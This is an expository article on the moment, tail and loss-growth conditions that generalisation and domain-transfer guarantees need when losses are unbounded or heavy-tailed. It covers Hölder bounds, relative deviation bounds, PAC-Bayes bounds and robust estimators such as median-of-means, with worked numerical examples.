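# Moment and loss-growth conditions in generalisation and transfer guarantees

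## Unbounded losses, finite moments and growth: what the conditions say

A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. A transfer guarantee covers the harder case in which the new data come from a different distribution, as when a spam filter fitted to one group of users is applied to a new user's mail. Both compare averages of a loss, the number that scores a single prediction, and a few enormous losses can dominate an average even if they are rare. The theorems therefore typically require the data to have enough finite moments, which are averages of powers of the data's magnitude, and the loss to grow no faster than some power of that magnitude. Some of these conditions are indispensable and others are needed only for a particular proof, and telling which is which requires knowing their exact statements.

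### Risk and the two gaps

Suppose a regression model f predicts the price y of a house from a list of features x. Its developers fitted it to sales in one city and want to use it in another. A data point is the pair z = (x, y), and the loss is ℓ(f, z) = (y − f(x))². The first city supplies the source distribution P, which generated the training data; the second supplies the target distribution Q, on which the model has to perform. The risk of f under P is its expected loss there,

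R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f, Z)],

and R_Q(f) is the same expectation under Q. The empirical risk R̂_P(f) is the plain average of the loss over the n training points. Adding and subtracting terms gives

R_Q(f) = R̂_P(f) + (R_P(f) − R̂_P(f)) + (R_Q(f) − R_P(f)).

The generalisation gap is the difference between risk and empirical risk under P, and the transfer gap is the difference between target risk and source risk. More source data narrows the generalisation gap but does not change the transfer gap of a fixed model f, which depends only on f, P and Q.

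The identity presupposes that R_P(f) is finite; otherwise it subtracts infinity from infinity. Aminian, Szpruch and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding Transfer Learning via Mean-field Analysis*, note that the expectation of a non-negative loss always exists but may equal +∞. (They split the target risk differently. Their learner sees some target data as well, so they write the target risk as the training error on those data plus a single gap.)

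Unbounded losses are not a problem in classification when the loss is the 0–1 error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that output 0 or 1 and measured their probability of error. Their first theorem bounds the target error by the source error, plus the L1 distance between the two input distributions, plus a term for how far the correct labels differ between the domains. The L1 distance is twice the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, so it never exceeds 2. Their second theorem replaces it with a smaller distance, which compares the distributions only on regions where two classifiers from the chosen class disagree, and adds the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Neither theorem needs a moment condition, because a loss of 0 or 1 always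 has a finite expectation, and moving probability mass ε from one place to another changes that expectation by at most ε.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, carried the argument over to general losses. If the loss never exceeds M, the transfer gap is at most M times the L1 distance, because

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ ∫ ℓ(f, z) |Q(dz) − P(dz)| ≤ M · ‖Q − P‖₁.

If the loss is unbounded, no such M exists, and a better proof would not help. Suppose we move mass ε from P to a point where the model's error is 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the L1 distance between the old and new distributions, 2ε, tends to zero, but the squared loss at the new point contributes ε · (1/ε)² = 1/ε to the risk, which tends to infinity. The model's risks under two distributions can therefore be arbitrarily far apart even when no modest sample could distinguish the distributions.

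Much of the literature still assumes that the loss is bounded by some constant M. Mansour and colleagues do so for regression losses that are a power of the absolute error, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats the condition. The theorems in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) require a bounded data space and a loss between 0 and M, although the paper's experiments use normally distributed data, which have unbounded support. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) explain in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* that boundedness usually has nothing to do with the statistical problem, but lets proofs use standard tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded variables strays from its mean.

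Most losses used for regression are unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists squared loss, absolute loss and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones) as examples, together with the log loss of classification, also known as cross-entropy. Squared loss is large only when the data or the predictions are, whereas log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, can be arbitrarily large even on bounded data. A model that gives probability zero to some outcome has infinite risk even if that outcome occurs only once in a million cases. No condition on the size of the data prevents this, so one has to restrict the model instead. For example, a logistic classifier with score s = θ·x has log loss at most log 2 + |s|, which grows only linearly in x.

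### Moments and tails

The moment of order p of a random variable X is E|X|^p, which may be infinite. If it is finite, so is every moment of lower order. An identity on which Cortes and colleagues build their proofs shows what a moment measures:

E|X|^p = ∫₀^∞ p t^(p−1) Pr(|X| > t) dt.

The moment is finite when the tail probability falls fast enough that its product with t^(p−1) has a finite integral. If Pr(|X| > t) falls roughly like t^(−a), where a is the tail index, this product behaves like t^(p−1−a), so the integral converges for p < a and diverges for p > a. The usual formal definition of the tail index, which *Spectral analysis of spatial-sign covariance matrices for heavy-tailed data with dependence* (2025) adopts, allows a slowly varying factor, such as a power of a logarithm, to multiply t^(−a). That factor determines whether the moment is finite when p = a.

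A Pareto variable with index a and minimum 1 has Pr(X > t) = t^(−a). Its moment of order p is a/(a − p) when p < a and infinite when p ≥ a. Similarly, Student's t-distribution has finite moments only for orders below its number of degrees of freedom, as *On the heavy-tailedness of Student's t-statistic* (2011) notes. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) simulates 1,000 draws from a t-distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, which has a mean but no finite variance. Most of the draws cluster tightly around zero, and a few lie very far out.

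Other variables have finite power moments of every order but no finite exponential moment, so many proofs do not cover them. An exponential moment is the expectation E[exp(cX)] for some c > 0, and most bounds that depend only logarithmically on the confidence level require it to be finite. When a non-negative X has a finite exponential moment, all its power moments are finite too, since exp(cX) is at least (cX)^p/p! for every whole number p. The converse is false, and the standard counterexample is the log-normal distribution, where X is the exponential of a normal variable. If that normal variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the moment of order p is exp(p²/2), which is finite for every p (about 1.6, 7.4, 90 and 2,981 for p from 1 to 4). But the power series for E[exp(cX)] has terms c^p exp(p²/2)/p!, and exp(p²/2) grows faster than p!/c^p for every c > 0, so the sum is infinite.

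Variables with stretched-exponential tails are a family of the same sort, with a dial on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with what statisticians call sub-Weibull variables, for which

Pr(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ).

Setting θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian variables, whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution, and θ = 1 gives tails like those of an exponential distribution. Below 1, the exponential moments can be infinite, although every power moment is finite. Squaring a variable halves its θ, because Pr(X² > t) = Pr(|X| > √t), so a loss can be heavy-tailed even when the data are not. For example, if a model's errors are normal, its squared error has θ = 1, and the square of the squared error, which is used to calculate the squared error's variance, has θ = 1/2.

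Authors use "heavy-tailed" in different ways. Some mean a power-law tail with an index; others, as in *Economic Networks*, mean only that no exponential moment is finite. The second meaning is broader, covering both the log-normal and the Pareto distribution, and is more convenient as long as one also states in each case whether the power moments are finite, because the practical difference is large. By a lemma of Zhang and colleagues, the expected maximum of n sub-Weibull draws with θ below 1 grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For Pareto draws with tail index a and a finite mean, it grows like n^(1/a). Increasing n from a million to a trillion multiplies the sub-Weibull rate by 4 when θ = 1/2, and the Pareto rate by 1,000 when a = 2. Proofs often have to treat lighter and heavier tails separately. For example, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) extends its bounds to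 unbounded inputs with separate results for sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed inputs, and calls for robust loss functions in the heavy-tailed case.

### Growth order and the composition rule

The moments of the data reach a guarantee only through the loss. A loss has growth order q if there is a constant C such that

ℓ(f, z) ≤ C (1 + |z|^q) for every data point z.

For a linear model f(x) = θ·x under squared loss, (y − θ·x)² ≤ 2y² + 2|θ|²|x|², so the growth condition holds with q = 2 and C = 2 max(1, |θ|²). Under absolute or Huber loss, it holds with q = 1 for the same model.

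To see what this buys, raise both sides to a power k ≥ 1 and use the inequality (1 + u)^k ≤ 2^(k−1) (1 + u^k), which holds for u ≥ 0. Taking expectations gives

E[ℓ(f, Z)^k] ≤ 2^(k−1) C^k (1 + E|Z|^(kq)).

By the composition rule, a loss with growth order q has a finite k-th moment if the data have a finite moment of order kq. Setting k = 1 gives a finite risk, and k = 2 gives a finite variance of the loss, which the usual rate for sample averages depends on.

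For example, suppose y follows a Pareto distribution with index 5 and minimum 1, and the model always predicts 0, so the loss is y². Then Pr(y² > t) = t^(−5/2), so the loss is Pareto with index 2.5. Its mean is 5/(5 − 2) = 5/3. Its second moment is the fourth moment of y, 5/(5 − 4) = 5, so its variance is 5 − 25/9 = 20/9, or about 2.2. Its third moment is the sixth moment of y, which is infinite. The risk and standard error are both finite, but a proof that requires a finite third moment does not apply to this loss.

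The model counts as much as the data do. A polynomial predictor of degree d produces predictions that grow like |x|^d, and squared loss doubles the exponent, for a growth order of 2d. Let the Pareto variable with index 5 now be the input x, let the correct answer always be 0, and let the model predict x^d:

| Degree d | Growth order | Tail index of the loss | Mean of the loss | Variance of the loss |
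|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5/3 | 20/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | infinite |
| 3 | 6 | 0.83 | infinite | undefined |

The data are the same in every row. A cubic term with any nonzero coefficient makes the risk infinite, but the training error does not show this because an average of finitely many numbers is always finite. A neural network with piecewise-linear activations is safer in this one respect because, with its weights fixed, its output grows at most linearly in the input at any depth, so squared loss keeps growth order 2.

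The rule is a sufficient condition, but it is sometimes stronger than necessary. Suppose that y = θ·x + e, with a heavy-tailed input x and a well-behaved noise term e. A model that has found θ exactly has loss e², which does not depend on x, so one could assume moments of the noise alone. However, a finite, noisy sample rarely yields θ exactly. A model with coefficients θ′ has loss (e + (θ − θ′)·x)², which again depends on the tail of x, with the same index as before but scaled down by the size of the error.

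The constant C poses a further problem because it depends on f. Training chooses f using the sample, so most theorems cover every model in a class at once and need one C for all of them. With such a constant, C(1 + |z|^q) is an envelope, a single function that lies above the loss of every model in the class, and its expectation is finite if the data have a finite moment of order q. Cortes and colleagues point out that some problems have no suitable envelope. In importance weighting, which multiplies each source loss by a weight to mimic the target, this can happen even with common distributions. They assume instead that each loss in the class has a finite moment of some order above 1.

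### Density ratios, divergences and Hölder's inequality

That weight is the density ratio, the target density divided by the source density at a point:

w(z) = dQ/dP (z).

Its mean under P is 1, and it turns target expectations into source expectations, so that R_Q(f) = E_P[w(Z) ℓ(f, Z)]. This requires that Q put no mass where P has none. The common divergences all summarise the size of w in a single number. The KL divergence is its expected logarithm under the target,

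KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w].

The chi-squared divergence is its variance under the source,

χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w²] − 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, is a rescaled logarithm of its α-th moment,

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[w^α].

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) collects the relations between the Rényi, KL and χ² divergences. D_α never decreases as α grows, it becomes the KL divergence at α = 1, and it equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Hence KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ². If the target Q puts mass where the source P has none, the KL divergence and every D_α with α above 1 are infinite by definition. The paper shows why this convention matters with an example in which the source puts all its mass on one point and the target splits its mass evenly between that point and another. The average of w² over the source is then 1/4,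 which looks harmless only because the average leaves out the point where the source has no mass. Wasserstein and growth-class distances, which need no density ratio, can stay finite in such cases.

When the target Q is the source P restricted to an event, D_α is the same for every order α. If the event has probability 1/10, then w is 10 on the event and 0 elsewhere, and D_α = log 10, or about 2.3. In general, the values at different orders can differ without limit, even for normal distributions. Van Erven and Harremoës give a formula for normal distributions under which D_α is finite only when (1 − α) times the target variance plus α times the source variance is positive. If the source is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and the target is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, the KL divergence is about 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

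Most proofs that combine a density ratio with an unbounded loss separate the two by Hölder's inequality. For any r, s > 1 with 1/r + 1/s = 1,

E|XY| ≤ (E|X|^r)^(1/r) · (E|Y|^s)^(1/s).

The case r = s = 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Putting the density ratio in the place of X and the loss in the place of Y bounds the target risk:

R_Q(f) ≤ (E_P[w^r])^(1/r) · (E_P[ℓ^s])^(1/s).

Every term on the right is a source expectation. A larger r requires higher moments of the ratio but lower moments of the loss. In the example with y² and index 5, let the target be the top tenth of the source. Then E_P[w²] = 10 and E_P[ℓ²] = 5, so the bound with r = 2 is √50, or about 7.1. The true target risk is about 4.2. Using only w ≤ 10 would give a bound of ten times the source risk, about 16.7.

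### Finite risk, finite bound, small bound

Three questions about a transfer guarantee are easily confused: whether the target risk is finite, whether the bound is finite, and whether the bound is small enough to be useful.

The target risk can be infinite even when the source and target distributions look close by a standard measure. If the loss is still y² and the source is still Pareto with index 5, but the target is Pareto with index 1.5, the density ratio w is 0.3 y^3.5 and the KL divergence is about 1.13, less than in the top-tenth example. Yet the target has no finite second moment, so the target risk is infinite and no correct theorem can give a finite bound. Hölder's inequality doesn't give one either. By the composition rule, E_P[w^r] is finite only for r below 5/3.5 = 10/7, so s must be above 10/3. The bound then requires a finite source moment of order above 20/3, but the source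 has finite moments only below order 5.

For the two normal distributions, again with loss y², the target risk is 2, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is infinite because the chi-squared divergence is infinite. This is a limitation of the proof, since choosing r = 3/2 and s = 3 gives E_P[w^(3/2)] = 2^(1/4) and E_P[ℓ³] = 15, and hence a bound of about 2.8.

Requiring a moment to be finite does not ensure that the resulting bound is small. The classification theorems of Ben-David and colleagues always give finite bounds, but if the source and target inputs do not overlap, the L1 distance is 2 and the first theorem bounds an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, by a number above 2. Bounds for unbounded losses can be even larger. A log-normal loss whose logarithm has mean 0 and variance 9 has finite moments of every order, so it satisfies any condition requiring a finite power moment. Its median is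 1, but its second moment is about 66 million.

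## Averaging a heavy-tailed loss over one training set

When the source and target distributions coincide, the transfer gap is zero and only the generalisation gap remains. For a single model f chosen without looking at the sample, the empirical risk R̂ is an average of n independent losses, each with mean equal to the risk R. We drop the subscript P while there is only one distribution. How far R̂ can lie from R depends on the tail of the loss, the confidence required, and whether R̂ is above or below R.

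### From Hoeffding's inequality to a p-th moment

If every loss lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(|R̂ − R| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/M²).

Boundedness enters at a single step. The proof applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of the average, so that for any λ > 0

Pr(R̂ − R > t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E exp(λ(ℓ − R)))^n.

For a loss between 0 and M, the expectation on the right is at most exp(λ²M²/8), and setting λ = 4t/M² gives the inequality. Power-law and log-normal losses have no finite exponential moment, so the expectation is infinite for every λ > 0 and the method gives no bound.

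The average itself still works. By the law of large numbers, R̂ converges to R whenever R is finite, though the law gives no rate. A moment of order above 1 supplies one, and truncation shows how. Suppose that m_p = E[ℓ^p] is finite for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2. Choose a cap B, and split each loss into a small part, which equals ℓ if ℓ ≤ B and zero otherwise, and a remainder, which is nonzero only when ℓ exceeds B. The small part has variance at most B^(2−p) m_p, so its average has a standard error of at most (B^(2−p) m_p / n)^(1/2). Above the cap ℓ is at most ℓ^p / B^(p−1), so the remainder has mean at most m_p / B^(p−1). Raising the cap increases the first quantity and decreases the second. They are equal at B = (m_p n)^(1/p), where both come to

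m_p^(1/p) · n^(−(p−1)/p),

and the expected error of the plain average is at most three times this.

With p = 2 the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times the data. With p = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes 8 times the data. The factor rises to 64 at p = 1.2 and 2,048 at p = 1.1. Finite moments above the second do not improve the rate, because the average of even a bounded loss fluctuates by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss.

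### The price of confidence

A bound on the expected error leaves open how bad an unlucky sample can be. Let δ be the failure probability, the chance that the guarantee does not hold. When the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error of at most σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. If the loss has tails like those of a normal distribution with the same variance, the error is at most σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). In units of σ/√n, these come to:

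| Failure probability δ | Chebyshev | Sub-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5.4 |

Going from the first row to the last at the same error requires 50,000 times as much data under Chebyshev and about 4 times as much under the sub-Gaussian bound. If the loss has a finite moment only of some order p below 2, an inequality of von Bahr and Esseen leads to an error of order (m_p/δ)^(1/p) n^(−(p−1)/p), which also grows as a power of 1/δ.

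*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) cites an example by Olivier Catoni showing that Chebyshev's inequality is essentially the best possible bound for the plain average when only the variance is known. In a simple version, the loss equals c with probability δ/n and is otherwise zero, so its standard deviation σ is about c√(δ/n). With probability close to δ, the sample contains one such loss, and the average jumps to c/n, which equals Chebyshev's value of σ/√(nδ). For n = 1,000, δ = 0.001 and σ = 1, the loss is 1,000 once in a million draws. The risk is 0.001, but about one training set in a thousand has an average of 1.

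The central limit theorem does not contradict this, since it describes large n at a fixed δ. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) shows what happens with the further assumption that the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) stays below a fixed constant. The plain average then behaves like a sub-Gaussian one when δ is well above 1/n, but no longer does once δ is much smaller than 1/n.

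Small values of δ matter even when 95% confidence is enough overall, because training compares many models. The simplest way to cover 1,000 models at once with a total failure probability of 0.05 is to allow each model a failure probability of 0.00005. The Chebyshev factor is then 141, and the sub-Gaussian factor is 4.6.

### Errors in one direction

In the example with the rare loss of 1,000, the training average can exceed the risk by almost 1, but it can never fall more than 0.001 below the risk, because no loss is negative. Something similar holds for every non-negative loss. A single enormous draw can push the average up, but the average falls far below the mean only when a large share of the draws are small at the same time. This asymmetry helps because a guarantee about new data has to rule out that the training average understates the risk.

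The exponential method works in this direction because it needs only E[exp(−λℓ)], which never exceeds 1. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, used the asymmetry to obtain exponential bounds from a finite moment of order 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1. A short derivation, from Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, starts from the inequality

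e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p for u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2.

Put u = λℓ, take expectations, and use log y ≤ y − 1. The result is log E[exp(λ(R − ℓ))] ≤ λ^p m_p/p. Markov's inequality with the best λ then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + m_p^(1/p) · ( (p/(p−1)) · log(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p).

The rate in n is the same as with truncation, but the dependence on δ is now logarithmic, even if the loss has infinite variance. For example, the loss y² has second moment 5 when y is Pareto with index 5. With a sample of 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the margin is then 0.26, compared with 1.49 from Chebyshev's inequality.

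### From one model to a whole class

Aminian divides δ among the models of a finite class so that the bound covers every model training might choose. The bound then depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. An infinite class needs some measure of its richness, which is harder to handle under heavy tails because different models can have their large losses on different data points.

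A class can meet the condition of Cortes and colleagues, a finite moment of order α > 1 for each loss, and still have no envelope with a finite mean. Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and each model has loss w^(−1/2) on a subinterval of width w and zero loss elsewhere. The class contains a model for every such subinterval. Each loss has second moment exactly 1, so the class meets the condition with α = 2. But at every data point the models' losses have no upper bound, so the only envelope is infinite everywhere.

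Their proof turns the regression problem into one of classification. Since a non-negative variable's mean is the integral of its tail probabilities,

R(f) − R̂(f) = ∫₀^∞ ( Pr(ℓ > t) − P̂r(ℓ > t) ) dt,

where P̂r is the fraction of the sample for which the event happens. Classical theory bounds the difference inside the integral by a single small ε, for all models and all thresholds t. If losses stop at M, the integral is at most Mε. Without a maximum loss, integrating a constant ε up to infinity gives infinity.

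The remedy is a relative deviation bound, in which the permitted error shrinks along with the probability of the event. The count of sample points in a rare event has a smaller standard deviation than the count in a common one, so such a bound is plausible. Cortes and colleagues prove that for 1 < α ≤ 2, with high probability and for all the events at once,

Pr(A) − P̂r(A) ≤ ε · Pr(A)^(1/α),

where ε is of order n^(−(α−1)/α), times the square root of a logarithmic term for the class's richness and for 1/δ. (Their version adds a small constant under the root.)

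If α > 2, they use the square-root version. The moment condition implies Pr(ℓ > t) ≤ E[ℓ^α]/t^α, so the square root of the tail probability falls like t^(−α/2), and its integral converges because α/2 exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class then satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2Λ(α) · (E[ℓ^α])^(1/α) · √( (d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n ).

Here d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many points the events "ℓ(f, z) > t" can separate in every possible way. The factor Λ(α) is about 1.2 at α = 4, 1.3 at α = 3, 2.5 at α = 2.1 and 7.2 at α = 2.01, and it diverges as α approaches 2.

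For 1 < α ≤ 2, the α-th root of the tail probability can fall as slowly as 1/t, whose integral just fails to converge. Cortes and colleagues therefore apply the relative bound only up to a cutoff, use the tail probability itself beyond it, and combine the two parts with Hölder's inequality. This adds a further logarithmic factor but preserves the rate n^(−(α−1)/α). The rate at α = 2 is then the usual n^(−1/2) up to logarithms, so the divergence of Λ(α) is an artefact of the proof used for α > 2.

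The logarithmic dependence on δ is consistent with Chebyshev's inequality being sharp, because the displayed bound only limits how far the risk exceeds the average. The bound in the reverse direction has the sample's own α-th moment on the right, and this moment is large in exactly those samples that contain an extreme loss. The interval example shows why the moment is needed. An interval of width w around one training point has an average loss of w^(−1/2)/n, which grows without bound as w shrinks, though its true risk is only √w.

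Vladimir Vapnik had published the one-sided bounds earlier, in a 1998 book and a later one, with slightly different constants, but Cortes and colleagues found flaws in his proofs. In the 1998 proof for 1 < α ≤ 2, a key inequality does not follow from the assumption before it, because one of the integrals covers only part of the range. The later book uses Lagrange's method without justifying its steps. They had similar objections to the case α > 2. The proof of the relative deviation bound also had gaps. It relied on the fact that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability above 1/n is at least its mean with probability more than 1/4. They found no proof of this in the machine-learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri's in 2013. Earlier versions also divided by a quantity that could be zero. The new proofs confirm Vapnik's bounds up to constants.

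Eshima and colleagues reach a uniform bound by another route. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of the sample that changes by at most a fixed amount when one data point changes. Their version replaces the fixed amount with a condition on the p-th moment, for 1 < p ≤ 2, of how much the function could rise if one point changed, and it bounds only the chance of large values. Applied to the largest value of R(f) − R̂(f) over the class, it gives

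R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2𝓡_n + M_p^(1/p) · ( (p/(p−1)) · log(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p),

where M_p is the largest p-th moment in the class and 𝓡_n is the Rademacher complexity, the expected value of the largest average that any model's losses reach after random sign flips. The confidence term is the same as for a single model. However, as they point out, the moment condition does not ensure that 𝓡_n is finite. In the interval example it is infinite, since a narrow interval around one point with a positive sign makes the average arbitrarily large. The relative deviation bound of Cortes and colleagues still applies there, because intervals on a line form a very simple class of events.

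### Randomised models and stable algorithms

Not every guarantee treats all the models in a class alike. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over models, and they contain a penalty D, the KL divergence from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. The original bound assumes losses between 0 and 1. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, extend it by truncation, a method they take from Pierre Alquier's doctoral thesis. They apply a bound for bounded losses below the cap and Markov's inequality above it. Alquier's cap was √n whatever the moment. They set it at (m_p n)^(1/p), the value that balanced the two errors for a single model, and get

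R ≤ κ₁ R̂_B + (m_p / n^(p−1))^(1/p) · ( κ₂ (D + log(ξ/δ)) + 1/(p−1) ),

where R̂_B is the average of the losses below the cap and ξ is of order √n.

The rate n^(−(p−1)/p) now continues past p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. It can be faster than the normal fluctuations of an average because it applies to the excess over κ₁ times the training error, where κ₁ is larger than 1. Permitted pairs include κ₁ = 1.39 with κ₂ = 2 and κ₁ = 1.05 with κ₂ = 10. The fast rate is most useful when the training error is close to zero.

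The derivation also wrongly equates the contribution of losses above the cap B to the mean with the integral of Pr(ℓ > t) from B upwards. This omits the term B · Pr(ℓ > B). For losses above B, the inequality ℓ ≤ ℓ^p/B^(p−1) controls the whole contribution, so the stated result still holds for p ≤ 2 and needs only a different constant for larger p.

For losses with finite variance, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds contained a power of 1/δ and the chi-squared divergence. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace these with log(1/δ) and the KL divergence. In one setting from their comparison, with 10,000 data points, variance 1, training error 0.025, chi-squared divergence 200 and δ = 0.025, the three earlier bounds are about 0.92, 0.33 and 0.26, and theirs is about 0.17. Their bound is informative only when n is large enough relative to D, because it divides by a factor that is zero for small n.

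A different approach ignores the class of models and asks how much the trained model changes when one training point does. An algorithm for which this change is always small is called stable. Classical stability bounds assume that it never exceeds a constant β and that the loss is bounded. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, let the change be as large as β · H(z, z′), where z′ replaces z and H is a function with a finite p-th moment. They make a similar assumption, with a constant β′, about how the trained model's loss varies between data points. For p > 2, and leaving out constants and the moments themselves, the gap |R − R̂| is then at most of order

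(β n^(1/p) + β′ n^(−(1−1/p))) · δ^(−1/p) + (β √n + β′/√n) · log(1/δ) + β.

The first group of terms describes rare, large fluctuations, and the second describes ordinary ones. We should expect a power of 1/δ because the bound is two-sided. Their simulations show the change from one regime to the other. They also treat 1 < p < 2 and check the result against a Student's t variable with two degrees of freedom, where it gives the correct rate of tail decay.

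Assuming weaker moments also places a stricter requirement on β, which the rate alone does not show. For a bounded loss, β only has to tend to zero slightly faster than 1/log n, but in the new bound it has to fall faster than n^(−1/2). An algorithm with β of order 1/n meets both requirements, while one with β of order n^(−1/4) has a guarantee only for bounded losses. For bounding only how far a plain average of non-negative losses falls below its mean, the inequality of Eshima and colleagues is always tighter than the one that follows from Lei and colleagues' theorem.

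### Replacing the average

So far the estimate of the risk has been a plain average, or nearly so. A better estimator can have logarithmic dependence on δ in both directions. Suppose that a model's losses follow the distribution of y², with y Pareto of index 5, so that the true risk is 5/3, or about 1.67. Fifteen losses, in five blocks of three, might be

(1.1, 1.4, 1.0), (2.3, 1.2, 1.3), (1.1, 38.0, 1.5), (1.8, 1.0, 1.6), (1.2, 2.9, 1.1).

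A loss of 38 or more turns up in about one such sample in 600. Here it raises the plain average to 3.9. The median-of-means estimator averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. The five averages are 1.17, 1.60, 13.53, 1.47 and 1.73, so the estimate is 1.60. It would be the same if the large loss were 38 million. The median of all fifteen losses is 1.3, which is close to the distribution's median of 1.32, but the aim is to estimate the mean. Averaging within blocks before taking the median moves the estimate towards the mean.

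Lugosi and Mendelson give the guarantee and a short proof. Let each of k blocks contain m = n/k losses. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average is within 2σ/√m of R with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, and by Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the number of bad blocks, this has probability at most e^(−k/8). Boundedness is harmless at this point because each block simply counts as good or bad. Setting k to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, gives an error of at most

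σ √(32 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution with finite variance.

The median-of-means guarantee has a large constant. At δ = 0.05 it bounds the error by 9.8σ/√n, which is worse than the 4.5σ/√n that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the plain average. The two bounds are equal at a δ of about 0.006, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ median-of-means gives 21σ/√n against Chebyshev's 1,000σ/√n. The number of blocks also depends on δ, so the confidence level must be chosen before computing the estimate. Devroye and colleagues prove that no single estimator can have sub-Gaussian error at a whole range of confidence levels for every distribution with finite variance. A single estimator can do so if the variance is known to within a constant factor, or if the third moment is finite, in which case a number of blocks proportional to √n works for all but extremely small δ.

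Other estimators reduce the influence of large losses without forming blocks. Catoni's estimator is the number θ for which the sum of ψ(s(ℓ_i − θ)) is zero, where s is a scale, ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u, and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u). For small deviations ψ(u) is close to u, as in the plain average, but for large deviations it grows only logarithmically. Devroye and colleagues report that this estimator reduces the constant in the error bound from √32 to nearly √2, the best possible, if the variance is known or the kurtosis is bounded. The bound then guarantees the same error with about a sixteenth of the data.

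Huber's method uses a hard limit. It finds the θ for which the deviations ℓ_i − θ sum to zero after clipping each one to lie between −τ and τ. Simple truncation sets losses above a cap to zero or to the cap. It has the drawback, which *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) notes, that the result depends on where zero is: adding 100 to every loss would put the whole sample above a cap of 10. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, study a smooth alternative, (1/γ) log of the average of exp(γℓ_i), which for negative γ gives large losses less weight. On the same fifteen losses, the estimates are:

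| Estimator | Estimate (true risk 1.67) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.90 |
| Median-of-means, 5 blocks | 1.60 |
| Catoni, s = 0.5 | 2.23 |
| Huber, τ = 2 | 1.61 |
| Losses above 10 set to 0 | 1.37 |
| Losses above 10 set to 10 | 2.03 |
| Tilted, γ = −0.1 | 2.12 |

One sample is not enough to rank the methods, and the tuning constants matter as much as the choice of method. Huber's estimate would be 2.18 with τ = 10, and it equals the plain average if τ is large enough.

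Training with the Huber loss instead of squared error can also introduce bias. Feng and Wu (2025), in *Understanding Robust Machine Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study regression in which the outcome has a finite moment of order 1 + ε and the predictors may be unbounded. They give an example with skewed, mean-zero noise in which the function that minimises the Huber risk differs from the true regression function at every input. The bias arises because clipping cuts more from the longer tail, and more data does not remove it. A low Huber risk therefore does not guarantee accurate prediction. Feng and Wu relate Huber risk to prediction error up to a residual of order τ^(−2ε), so the threshold τ has to grow with the sample size, but slowly enough to keep the protection against outliers.

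The same trade-off arises if one truncates the inputs of a neural network instead of its losses. For single-layer transformers, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* assumes that every input matrix has norm below a constant B_X, and derives an excess risk (the risk beyond that of the best available model) of order 1/n, up to a complexity term. The leading constant grows linearly with B_X. One can cap unbounded inputs at a level that rises with n. If their norms have tail index a, a cap that leaves most samples untouched must grow like n^(1/a), so the rate weakens to n^(−(1−1/a)), or n^(−2/3) for a = 3, before counting the bias from truncation. In the paper's multi-layer bound, B_X drops out of the leading constant because the network normalises the output of each layer to a fixed size, which limits large values much as a cap would. The target function must still be bounded.

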